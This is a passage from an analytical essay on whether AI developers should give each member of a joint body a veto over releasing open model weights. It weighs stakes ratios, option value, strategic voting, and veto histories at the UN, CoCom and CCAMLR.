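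### When a wrong release could be catastrophic

People who favour a veto can reply that R might be far above all these thresholds. A release certain to cause a catastrophe would be easy to recognise, and few developers would consider it. The difficult case is a model that would probably do modest harm but has a small chance of doing enormous harm. Suppose a wrong release normally does ten times as much harm as a wrong block, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe a million times as harmful as a wrong block. On average it then does about 1,010 times as much harm, almost entirely because of the catastrophe.

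If the chance of catastrophe is instead one in 100,000, R is about 20. Five independent members who are each right 84.1% of the time should require unanimity in the first case and four yes votes in the second. Nobody can tell from experience which chance is right, because nobody has released thousands of such models and recorded how many led to catastrophe, so two developers who agree about everything a model can do today may still disagree about R by a factor of fifty.

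The usual ways of checking whether research is safe may not help much either. Armstrong gives the example of experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics raised the risk of an escape or an attack, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Those methods developed to deal with ordinary research problems, and Armstrong sees no reason to think they work for very rare disasters. If the same is true of AI developers' safety tests, the tests will be least accurate for the models with the highest stakes.

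When accuracy is low and the stakes are high, even giving every member a veto can be too weak a safeguard. With five members who are each right 60% of the time, an R of 20 is well above 7.6, so the group should refuse to publish the weights even if all five want to. Individual vetoes would still let the release through whenever all five made the same mistake. Before voting again, the group would need better evidence, for instance from an independent attempt to misuse the model.

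If the possible catastrophe is human extinction, some people would treat the loss as practically infinite. Then no number of yes votes could justify a release that had any chance of causing it. The same reasoning can count against blocking. If withholding a model slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, because defenders lacked a tool they needed to stop an attack, the loss from a wrong block would be practically infinite too. R would then be the ratio of two enormous losses, and would depend mainly on which catastrophe was more likely.

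Those who emphasise engineered pandemics and those who emphasise weakened defenders therefore disagree largely about R. People also disagree about how much harm a release adds to what attackers can already do with public models, and about how long a refusal would last. They may disagree about whose losses count, for example whether a year without a useful medical tool matters as much as an equally harmful cyberattack. A vote among developers cannot settle these questions, because each developer would vote according to its own answers.

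The group could at least choose R before it knew which model it would be voting on. Weitzman suggests that countries should ideally settle λ at a constitutional convention, well before anyone is ready to cool the planet and while they don't yet know which side they will be on. AI developers would find this harder. A company known for publishing weights already knows it will usually be the one asking for approval, so it would have a reason to argue for a low R.

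## Does it matter that a release cannot be undone and a refusal can?

The thresholds above are based on a single, final vote. In practice only approval is final, because members who refuse a release can vote again later. That is a reason to refuse more often, provided the members will know more by then and will change their votes if what they learn favors release. Otherwise, a refusal can last as long as a release. Each new vote is also another chance to approve a bad release by mistake.

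### When waiting is worth more than acting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced option value into environmental economics. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The land's crops are fairly predictable, but nobody knows whether the forest contains, say, valuable genetic information. An ordinary analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever, and leaves out the option of waiting to learn what the forest is worth before choosing. Waiting can be best even when clearing the forest now would do more good than harm on average.

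Suppose a model's release would either gain 10 or lose 6, with equal odds, and there is a 60% chance of learning which within a year. Releasing it now is worth 2 on average, so a group that had to make a final decision today should go ahead. If the group waits and the delay costs a tenth of the gain, a good release is worth 9. With a 60% chance, the group learns the truth and releases the model only if it is good, which is worth 4.5 on average. Otherwise it still knows nothing and should release the model anyway, which is worth 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth:

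0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.3

The table shows what happens if the delay is more expensive or teaches the group nothing.

| Choice | Gain from a good release | Chance of learning | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | none | 2 |
| Wait, and delay costs a tenth of the gain | 9 | 60% | 3.3 |
| Wait, and delay costs half the gain | 5 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Wait, and delay costs a tenth of the gain | 9 | none | 1.5 |

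With a 60% chance of learning, waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 36% of the gain. If the delay loses a tenth of the gain, the chance of learning has to be above one in six. The case for waiting depends on the group finding something out, not on a wrong release being worse than a wrong block, since the stakes ratio R is only 0.6 here. A member that blocks a release should therefore be able to say what the group will learn, how and by when.

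Irreversibility alone does not settle whether a release should need extra yes votes. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the original result against a critic, but they also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. They add that option value is not a separate benefit if the analyst has already accounted for what people may learn. Members who have compared releasing now with waiting have already considered irreversibility, so they count it twice if they then demand extra yes votes because of it.

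Option value is also not always large. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but much less than ordinary considerations did, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. The option-value result is also clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as publishing a set of weights, and doesn't always hold for choices of degree, such as how much computing power to use in training.

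### Learning without releasing

The example assumes that the group can learn whether a release is good without releasing the model. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. If the group can learn this only by taking the step, the case for taking at least a small part of it now is stronger. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil offshore to sell. But it can pay for biological research to learn what drilling would do to wildlife before it drills. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are more like the wildlife case.

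AI developers can learn a good deal about a model without releasing its weights, by testing it or watching how people use it on the developer's own servers. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, recommend studying how much outsiders improve models over time before making irreversible decisions about weights. They also suggest reversible services that support more of the uses people want open weights for, such as letting customers train a hosted model further. But developers can learn some things only by publishing the weights, including what thousands of people do with a model when nobody is watching them. A staged release like GPT-2's, in which smaller versions came out first, can provide some of this information, though a small model may reveal little about what a larger one can do.

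Waiting can also be better even if the group learns nothing, because the harm may shrink. Suppose software companies use the year to repair flaws that the model could exploit, so that a bad release loses 4 instead of 6. If the delay reduces the gain by a tenth, a release next year is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 now. The harm would also shrink if equally capable models became public in the meantime, because a release would add less to what attackers could already do, but the benefits would shrink for the same reason.

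### Refusals that last

A member can change its vote but does not have to. If the members vote again every year with the same mistaken estimates, a veto will still block the same good releases ten years later.

Even a small amount of stubbornness can make waiting worse than releasing. Suppose the group in the worked example will release the model only on good news. Waiting is then worth 2.7 if every member would accept good news, and nothing if even one would not. Releasing immediately is worth 2, so waiting is better only if there is at least a 74% chance that all of them would accept it. If five members decide independently, each must be at least 94% likely to change its mind when the evidence supports a release.

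The time lost to a refusal cannot be recovered either. Kembery and colleagues point out that safety researchers need substantial access to models. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones will be dangerous, now may be the critical time for that research, and restricting access could increase the later risk. Defenders who need a model to find weaknesses in their own systems face a similar problem. A developer that is a few months ahead can lose its lead during a year-long refusal, and by then newer models may have made its model much less useful.

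The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change. Waiting for better science could avoid wasting money on unnecessary measures, but the climate keeps warming while governments wait. Both choices rule out some later options, and the group has to compare what it would lose with each.

### How long to delay superintelligence

The largest claimed harm from delay is lost lives. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that not building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is also unsafe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

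His basic model counts only people alive today. It assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

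Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls over time as safety research advances. The table shows the delay that maximises life expectancy for each of several starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
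| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

As in the simpler example, waiting is pointless if it makes nothing safer. The best delay is also short when safety research is very fast, because most of the reduction in risk comes early.

Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that people have a constant one in forty chance of dying each year before superintelligence, which is about three times the actual rate. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population.

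In its more detailed versions, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separates the time before a system is ready from a pause between readiness and deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Under many of the settings he tries, the best pause at that stage lasts a few months to a few years, and reaching the stage sooner is often worthwhile. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, members should be reluctant to block a larger training run and more willing to delay releasing the finished model.

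He also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy then has no fixed launch date and instead allows an early launch after good results and requires a longer wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 but reduces the risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge act on the results, which brings back the problem of the stubborn member.

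Those who argue for slowing down start from different assumptions. Bostrom is answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard catastrophe as almost certain and want a global ban. Others think even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify an indefinite moratorium. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, and he calls it abhorrent to accelerate its development under present circumstances.

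Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom leaves out everyone who might be born later, and he stresses that a complete judgment would have to consider more than he does in the paper. In earlier work he showed that very long delays can be right if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. His basic model also measures outcomes only by average life expectancy. By that measure, it would be acceptable for 97% of people to die immediately so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would think fair.

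Even if Bostrom is right about superintelligence, refusing to publish one model's weights does much less harm than never building it. A developer can keep offering the model on its own servers, so medical researchers could still use it. The lives at stake are those that open weights would save but hosted access would not.

Bostrom's other warning, that a short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban, does apply to a veto. He worries less about a leading developer pausing to use part of its lead for precautions, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up. A veto has no such limit unless the rule sets one, for instance by making blocks expire.

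### Voting again and again

The theory of option value was developed for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore the option to wait, whereas a member of a group cannot stop the others from using it. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that votes on an irreversible project and, if it refuses, votes again after its members have learned how the project would affect them. They find that being allowed to postpone the decision can leave a group worse off, even under the best possible voting rule.

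In the model's main case, a simple majority would be best if the group had to decide at once. With the option to wait, the best requirement rises to about 64–67% of the votes, however many voters there are. A higher requirement makes people warier of bad projects and readier to approve good ones early, since they fear that others will block them later, but requiring unanimity would be too strict. The voters in this model have different interests, so the percentage doesn't carry over directly to developers who share a goal. Still, irreversibility alone raises the requirement by surprisingly little.

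When members do share a goal, repeated votes bring back the unilateralist's curse in another form, because the group has to approve a bad release by mistake only once. The table assumes that five members vote up to ten times, make new and independent errors each time, and stop once they approve the release.

| Approval rule | Wrong release in one vote | Wrong release within ten votes | Good release blocked in one vote | Good release blocked in all ten |
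|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3.1% | 27% | 3.1% | under 0.001% |
| Four of five | 0.28% | 2.7% | 18.1% | under 0.001% |
| All | 0.01% | 0.1% | 57.8% | 0.4% |

Over ten votes, majority rule lets through a bad release worth −1 more than a quarter of the time. Unanimity makes the fewest mistakes, but takes an average of 2.4 votes to approve a good release. If each refusal loses a tenth of what a good release would gain, and good and bad releases are equally common, requiring four yes votes out of five is the best of the three rules when R is 1. Unanimity becomes the best once R exceeds about 4.4, compared with 149 when there is only one vote. Repeated voting is therefore a much stronger argument for a veto than irreversibility alone.

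It depends, however, on the members making new errors every time and forgetting how they voted before. If their errors never change, ten votes are no different from one, and the threshold for unanimity returns to at least 149. If the errors are new each time, the earlier votes are as informative as the latest. If a release loses four to one nine times and then wins three to two, the total is 12 yes votes and 38 no votes, so the group should still refuse it. Keeping a running total would prevent most of these mistakes without giving anyone a veto.

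In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) study repeated votes between a reversible option and an irreversible one. They too find that a simple majority adopts the irreversible option too easily. Voters who expect that option to win soon have little reason to keep opposing it, so their expectation can bring about the result even when the group should never adopt it. Requiring a larger majority can prevent this, and setting the requirement too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

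They also examine a rule that requires majorities in two consecutive votes, an idea they take from the economist Kenneth Rogoff. In the five-member example, this would cut the chance of a wrong release within ten votes from 27% to about 0.8%. A good release would need an average of 2.1 votes, slightly fewer than under unanimity. If the members made the same errors every time, the rule would wrongly block a good release only 3.1% of the time. But even an obviously good release has to wait for the second vote.

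To reduce such delays, Moldovanu and Rosar propose that either side could win outright by a large enough margin, with a new vote only when the result is close. For AI models, this rule would let members approve a clearly good release at once, but a refusal by a large enough margin would also be final.

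## How do members behave when any one of them can block?

The calculations so far assume that each member votes only on its own evidence, but members who understand the rule may not. An honest member will sometimes approve a release it doubts, because the others' consent is evidence that the release is good. A selfish member may refuse a release it knows is good.

### Why an honest doubter might vote yes

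A veto matters only when everyone else has voted yes, so a doubter should weigh its own evidence against all of theirs. In the earlier group of five, each member is right 84.1% of the time and the prior odds are even. If the members' errors are independent, the doubter should vote yes unless the stakes ratio R is above about 149. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 6.3.

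The other four can reason the same way, which creates the same difficulty that lone actors faced. If everyone votes yes regardless of their evidence, a doubter learns nothing from their consent. In a stable outcome, members with favourable evidence vote yes, and those with unfavourable evidence vote yes only some of the time.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes strategic voting in juries that must be unanimous to convict. Releasing a bad AI model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant, and blocking a good one corresponds to acquitting a guilty defendant. People usually defend unanimity as a protection against wrongful conviction, even if it leads to more wrongful acquittals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that strategic jurors can undermine this protection, so that both errors are common, and that a larger jury may convict innocent defendants more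 often.

The table shows what their reasoning implies for the five members and for a group of twenty when both errors are equally harmful. Each member knows only whether its own evidence is favourable or unfavourable.

| Group and rule | How members vote | Wrong release | Wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, majority | On their own evidence | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Five, all must agree | On their own evidence | 0.01% | 57.8% |
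| Five, all must agree | Strategically | 8.5% | 31.7% |
| Twenty, all must agree | On their own evidence | under 0.001% | 96.8% |
| Twenty, all must agree | Strategically | 11.7% | 32.1% |

In the group of five, a member with unfavourable evidence votes yes about 54% of the time. Strategic voting makes unanimity much less obstructive, but it raises the chance that a bad release gets through from one in 10,000 to about one in twelve. A majority vote would be less obstructive and let fewer bad releases through. In the group of twenty, a member with unfavourable evidence votes yes about 88% of the time, because nineteen other members have apparently approved. The chance of a bad release stays near 13% however large the group becomes. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the model, uses "Jury Paradox" for the fact that this chance never shrinks to zero.

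The paradox mainly counts against using a veto for decisions with moderate stakes, and people who want a veto usually believe that R is high. When R is between 149 and 4,194, the range in which unanimity is the best rule for five members, a doubter has no reason to vote against its own evidence. When R is 20, doubters under unanimity vote yes about 13% of the time, and the group wrongly releases a model in 0.14% of cases. That is less often than under a four-fifths rule, but the group blocks 52% of good releases, compared with 18% under the four-fifths rule. Strategic voting under unanimity lets through more bad releases than a majority vote only when R is below about 2.

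The size of the effect also depends on members having only two levels of evidence. If the five members have numerical estimates instead, each can use a threshold, like the four members earlier. When R is 1, each should refuse only if its estimate is below about −1.14. Together they would then release a model worth −1 about 5.3% of the time and block one worth +1 about 7.8% of the time. A majority vote is still better, but by much less. These figures are probably a better guide than those in the table, because an AI developer usually has more evidence than a single favourable or unfavourable test result.

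### Do people vote this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Their subjects decided in groups which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Seven out of ten balls were red in one jar and blue in the other. Each subject privately drew one ball, so each had evidence that was right 70% of the time, and everyone earned more if the group chose correctly. One of the two answers stood for conviction. The experimenters varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether the group held a straw poll before the vote.

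Under unanimity without a straw poll, many subjects voted to "convict" even though their own ball suggested innocence. In groups of three, subjects with such a ball voted to convict 36% of the time, compared with the 31% that the theory predicts. In groups of six, they did so 48% of the time, compared with a predicted 65%. Subjects were therefore more willing to vote against their own evidence in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than it would be for fully strategic players.

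That difference has a large effect on the group's decisions. If 65% of those whose evidence suggested innocence voted to convict, along with everyone whose evidence suggested guilt, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant about 19% of the time. If 48% did, the group would do so about 7% of the time. Some subjects also voted to acquit when their own evidence suggested guilt, and under unanimity one such vote prevents a conviction. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

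The experiment supports the central claim about individuals, that people with a veto discount their own doubts when they know the rest of the group must agree, but not the claim that a veto lets through more bad decisions than a majority vote. The subjects played for small sums and their errors were independent, so developers considering a dangerous model might well behave differently. They would have more to fear from a mistake, and *It Only Takes One* found that some people avoid acting when they would be solely responsible for a bad outcome. Under a veto, nobody who votes yes is solely responsible for a release. The same aversion might make a member reluctant to be the only one who stopped a useful model.

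### Talking before the vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out the discussion jurors have before they vote. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), adds either this discussion or the possibility of a mistrial. He found that jurors then vote on their own evidence under general conditions, and that when they do, unanimity performs better than any other voting rule.

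Discussion helps because a doubter no longer has to guess what the others know. If five members who share a goal hold an honest straw poll and find that four have favourable evidence, all five know that the odds are 149 to 1. With R at 20, they should all vote yes, including the doubter. If the poll is three to two, they should all vote no. The group then makes the same decisions as under the best rule, and a veto does no harm because nobody has a reason to use it alone. In the experiment, most subjects reported their evidence truthfully in the straw poll, and the poll strongly influenced their later votes.

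A strategic juror has less reason to vote against the evidence when a mistrial is possible. Many juries must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and if they cannot agree, the prosecutor may try the case again. A juror's vote can therefore matter when all the others want to convict and also when all the others want to acquit, and these situations give the juror opposing incentives. An asymmetric veto lacks this balance because a single no vote blocks the release, even if the members do not all agree that the model is too dangerous. Coughlan's argument about mistrials would apply only if a divided vote led to another hearing and a final refusal needed everyone's support.

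In 2007 the economists Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv generalised the argument about discussion. They found that if members can talk freely, every voting rule short of unanimity can produce the same set of results. A group could reach the same agreements under a four-fifths rule as under a majority vote, because members who expect the others to follow the discussion have nothing to gain by departing from it. Unanimity is different because one member can reject the discussion's conclusion and stop the release alone. The result concerns what is possible, so a group may still get stuck in a worse pattern. It also assumes that talking takes no time or effort. If it does, five members who need three votes may stop listening once three of them agree, whereas with a veto they must hear the last doubter.

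A veto can discourage candour. In 2006 David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved that members will share everything they know under unanimity only if they all know that they want the same thing. Members who are unsure of one another's preferences may in some cases speak openly under majority rule when they would not under unanimity. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Susannah Chen's earlier report on this line of research, Feddersen says unanimity does not promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

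Suppose one member of a group of five is a developer that would approve a release at odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, while a more cautious member requires 200 to 1. The developer has an unfavourable result, and the other four members have favourable ones. If the developer reveals its result, the odds are 149 to 1, which is enough for the developer but not for the cautious member, who blocks the release. If the developer claims that its result was favourable, the odds appear to be 4,194 to 1, and everyone consents. Under a majority vote, the developer would gain nothing from lying if the other three members were satisfied with 149 to 1, because the cautious member could not stop them.

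The problem is worse when members cannot check one another's evidence. Developers run many safety tests privately, and a company that wants to publish a model might describe its tests without mentioning the one that worried it. A veto gives the company more reason to leave that test out if any member might be very cautious. The veto could therefore leave its holder relying on more selective evidence.

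### Refusals that serve the member's own interests

Discussion works with honest members because they should drop a mistaken objection once they learn the truth. But a member that benefits from a refusal can learn that a release is safe and still refuse. Better information may even make the member more determined to block it, because a safe and useful model is a greater competitive threat.

The simplest reason to block a release is to protect a lead. A company that sells access to the best model on its own servers would lose some customers if a rival published the weights of a model almost as good, because those customers would run that model themselves. For each month the company blocks the release, it keeps their payments. It can cite a real safety concern, since almost any capable model could be misused in some way.

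A member can also demand something in return for its consent. Suppose a release would gain its developer 10 units and harm nobody. Under a veto, the developer needs the consent of four others, and each can threaten to block the release unless it receives a share, which economists call a hold-up. If each holds out for 3, they demand 12 in total, and the developer abandons a release from which all five could have gained. Under a majority vote, the developer needs only two of the four. If one asks for too much, the developer can turn to another, so nobody can demand a large share. Instead of a share, a member might ask for access to computing power, or for a yes vote on its own next model, which would lead members to approve releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

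James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When a decision requires more votes, the group is less likely to harm members who oppose it, but agreement takes more time and bargaining. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) tested this account in a laboratory. As predicted, groups tended towards less restrictive voting rules when reaching a decision was expensive and the harm to outvoted members was small. Less restrictive rules also led to higher group profits. Profits in a laboratory game are a poor measure of a policy meant to prevent disasters, and the harm to outvoted members might be very large if a model helped someone start a pandemic. Still, the experiment suggests that the expense of bargaining can offset much of the protection a veto offers.

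An asymmetric veto favours caution only when withholding a model is safer than releasing it. The most worrying possibility is that a member blocks a release that would make the others safer. A small model that finds flaws in hospital software might be useful mainly to defenders, but a company that sells a competing security service might block it to avoid losing business. If a safer replacement for a published model counts as a new release, it also needs everyone's consent, and one refusal leaves the more dangerous version as the best one available.

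Governments have made decisions under a rule that lets any one member block, but no group of AI developers has yet done so. Three of the records of those government decisions include long series of refusals.

| Group | What members blocked | Who blocked it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Security Council | Membership for Ireland, Italy, Japan and others | Mainly the Soviet Union | Nine years for Ireland, from 1946 to 1955 |
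| CoCom, the Western export-control group | Exceptions for selling embargoed goods to the Soviet Union | The United States | About nine years, from 1980 to 1989 |
| CCAMLR, the Antarctic fisheries commission | New marine reserves | Mainly China and Russia | No new reserve since 2016 |

### United Nations membership

A country can join the United Nations only if the Security Council recommends it, and any permanent member can veto the recommendation. In August 1946 the Soviet Union vetoed Ireland, Portugal and Transjordan (now Jordan) on the grounds that it had no diplomatic relations with them. Over the next nine years it vetoed many other applicants, several of them more than once.

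Some of the Soviet Union's objections to new UN members may have been sincere. Ireland and Portugal had stayed neutral in the Second World War, and the Soviet government could have doubted that they met the Charter's requirement to be peace-loving. But in 1947 it offered to admit Italy and Finland if the Western powers would also admit Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. When they refused, it vetoed Italy and Finland. The next year the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its consent to one applicant depend on the admission of others, but the vetoes continued.

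The trade went ahead in December 1955, when the United Nations admitted sixteen countries at once, including Ireland, Italy, Finland and Portugal as well as Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The Soviet Union changed its vote because it had obtained what it wanted, not because it had learned anything new about the applicants. This is good evidence that its earlier refusals were mainly a bargaining tool. The government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, had vetoed Mongolia during the negotiations. The Soviet Union responded by vetoing Japan, which had no part in the quarrel but had to wait another year for admission.

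Most of these vetoes look wrong in hindsight as judgments of the applicants. Ireland and Italy became ordinary members, and admitting them did none of the harm that would have justified keeping them out. But the Soviet government had some reason to bargain, because the Western powers had enough votes in the Council to keep its allies out without a veto, and did so for years. If the organisation benefits from including nearly every country, the vetoes may have helped by forcing both sides to admit states they disliked. The applicants still lost years of voting in the General Assembly.

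### CoCom's export exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950. The United States and its allies used it to agree on goods they would not sell to communist countries, such as advanced computers and machine tools. It eventually had seventeen members. A government needed every member's consent to make an exception for a particular sale of listed goods. This is close to an asymmetric veto over AI releases, because any member could keep a potentially dangerous technology from spreading.

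During the 1970s the members granted many exceptions. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States began refusing exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union. This policy lasted until 1989, the year Soviet troops left, which suggests that the refusals were partly a punishment. A West German or British company could not win an exception by proving that its machine was harmless, because the American government was no longer deciding only on the machine's merits. Allied governments and businesses also complained that American officials used the controls in ways that favoured American exporters. These complaints are hard to check because CoCom kept its discussions confidential.

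Some refusals were probably useful. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine evaded the controls and sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, with computer controls from Kongsberg in Norway. American officials said the sale helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. Others pointed out that the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived. If the officials were even partly right, blocking legal sales of similar machines protected the allies from a serious and lasting loss.

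A blanket refusal also stopped sales with little military value, and by the late 1980s equivalent computers were often easy to buy elsewhere. Some blocks were therefore useful and others needless, but the proportion is unknown because a refused sale leaves little evidence of what the buyer would have done with the goods.

### Antarctic marine reserves

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, and its 27 members decide by consensus. According to *620 000 tonnes de krill pêchées, zéro nouvelle aire protégée en Antarctique* (2026), the rule was meant to ensure that everyone who might fish there accepted the same restrictions, but has gradually become a veto for any member that opposes a new reserve.

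In 2009 the members committed to creating a network of reserves. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* reports that seventeen years later there are only two. Proposals for East Antarctica, two parts of the Weddell Sea, and 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, the last from Argentina and Chile, are still pending. China and Russia blocked the Peninsula reserve again at the October 2026 meeting, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*.

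Taipei Times (2014) reported that China and Russia had again blocked proposals for marine reserves that supporters had pursued for four years, and that objections the year before had concerned the reserves' size. The members eventually agreed on a reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016 after limiting its term to 35 years, a compromise that addressed at least some of the stated concerns. No other proposal has succeeded since.

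China has an obvious interest in the outcome, because its fleet took 37% of the krill catch in 2025 and the proposed Peninsula reserve covers waters where that fishing is concentrated. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, and companies turn them into fish feed and omega-3 supplements. Russia's reasons are less clear, since Norway and China now do most of the krill fishing. Lowy Institute's *Fundamental governing principle Antarctic Treaty System under threat* argues that Russia rejects the scientific evidence and that both countries now veto proposals without looking for a compromise. ICAS's *The Antarctic Deadlock* treats the dispute as part of wider geopolitical divisions. If these accounts are right, more scientific evidence would not bring about an agreement.

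The objectors' position is defensible on the merits. A large reserve could close productive fishing grounds for decades, and governments can reasonably disagree about how much closure the evidence supports. In 2026 China proposed its own reserve, in what it calls the Cosmonauts Sea, along with rules that would limit the size and duration of reserves and could permit fishing in them. This might be an honest attempt at compromise, but Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, is more suspicious, finding that the proposed rules mirror changes Russia had pushed for. Zac Goldsmith, a former British environment minister quoted in ABC Color's *Termina sin acuerdo la reunión en Tasmania para ampliar la protección* (2026), thinks the deadlock may be starting to break.

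The refusals probably did some harm, although it is hard to measure. Krill catches rose from about 126,000 tonnes in 2009 to 620,000 in the latest seasons, and much of the fishing was near the Peninsula. The Ritz Herald's *ASOC Calls on CCAMLR to Adopt Antarctic Peninsula MPA*, a statement by a coalition of conservation groups campaigning for the reserves, cites evidence that the fishing harms whales, seals and penguins. It adds that the Antarctic fur seal was recently listed as endangered and that krill availability was identified as a driver of its decline. The region is also warming rapidly, so the seals' decline alone doesn't show how much a reserve would have helped.

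Failing to renew an existing safeguard had a quicker effect. A measure that spread krill fishing across several areas expired in 2024, after China and Russia blocked its renewal. The overall catch limit stayed in place, but fleets could now take much more of it from the areas richest in wildlife. In 2025 they reached the limit of 620,000 tonnes early for the first time, and *620 000 tonnes de krill pêchées, zéro nouvelle aire protégée en Antarctique* attributes this directly to the loss of the measure. They reached it early again in 2026. If any AI developer could block a joint decision in the same way, one member could end a temporary limit on training or a joint monitoring scheme by refusing to extend it.

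The same consensus rule has also stopped more intensive fishing. In 2025, according to the conservation group CCC Chile, a coalition of countries prevented a substantial expansion of the industry. In 2026 Norway proposed a higher krill limit, but not every member agreed. Of all the blocks in CCAMLR's record, these are the most plausibly useful, because the existing limit is meant to be precautionary and fleets have already concentrated their catch where predators feed. It is too early to know how much damage a higher limit would have done, but members can still raise the limit later if research shows that the krill can support more fishing.

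## What does a veto achieve if actors outside it can release?

A Soviet veto could keep Ireland out of the United Nations because no other body could let it in. CoCom's export refusals achieved less once buyers could get equivalent computers elsewhere. A veto over AI releases would have the same weakness, because it would bind only the developers that had joined, and any outsider with an equally capable model could still release it.

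Suppose five of the eight or more developers able to publish a near-frontier model agree to a veto, and three stay out. Each outsider has a model equivalent to the one the members are voting on, and a 16% chance of misjudging a release worth −1 as worthwhile. The chance that at least one of the three publishes is about 40%, however the members vote. With ten outsiders, it is 82%.

The next three columns give the chance that somebody, inside or outside the group, releases a model worth −1. The last column gives the chance that nobody releases a model worth +1.

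| Outsiders | Wrong release, no agreement | Wrong release, majority vote | Wrong release, veto | Good release missed, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% | 0.01% | 58% |
| 1 | 65% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 93% | 83% | 82% | under 0.001% |

With three outsiders, a veto still cuts the chance of a wrong release from 75% to 40%, but a majority vote does almost as well. The outsiders also correct the veto's mistakes, because at least one of the three will nearly always favor a good release that the members block.

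Members should be more reluctant to release when outsiders could also do so, though. The members' decision matters only if every outsider has declined to publish, and those refusals are evidence that the release is bad. With no outsiders, one objection among five should prevail only when the stakes ratio R exceeds 149. Each outsider that has declined divides that threshold by 5.3, so it falls to 28 with one outsider and to 1 with three. A veto is then easier to defend but prevents far fewer wrong releases. The lower thresholds assume that the outsiders already have an equivalent model and have decided not to publish it. If an outsider is still training its model, its silence is not evidence about whether the release is bad.

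Recruiting members prevents more wrong releases than tightening the voting rule does. If one of the three outsiders joined, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40% to about 29%, while replacing a majority vote with a veto lowers it by only two percentage points. A veto might also deter a company that expects its own releases to be good from joining, since it has much more to fear from a veto than from a majority vote. The chance of a wrong release would be about 30% with six members under a majority vote and two outsiders, compared with 40% with five members under a veto and three outsiders.

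A veto's effect also depends on which companies join. A veto among developers that already keep their weights private would prevent few releases, because those developers mostly weren't planning any. To change much, the agreement would have to include the companies that do publish their weights, and they would give up the most by joining.

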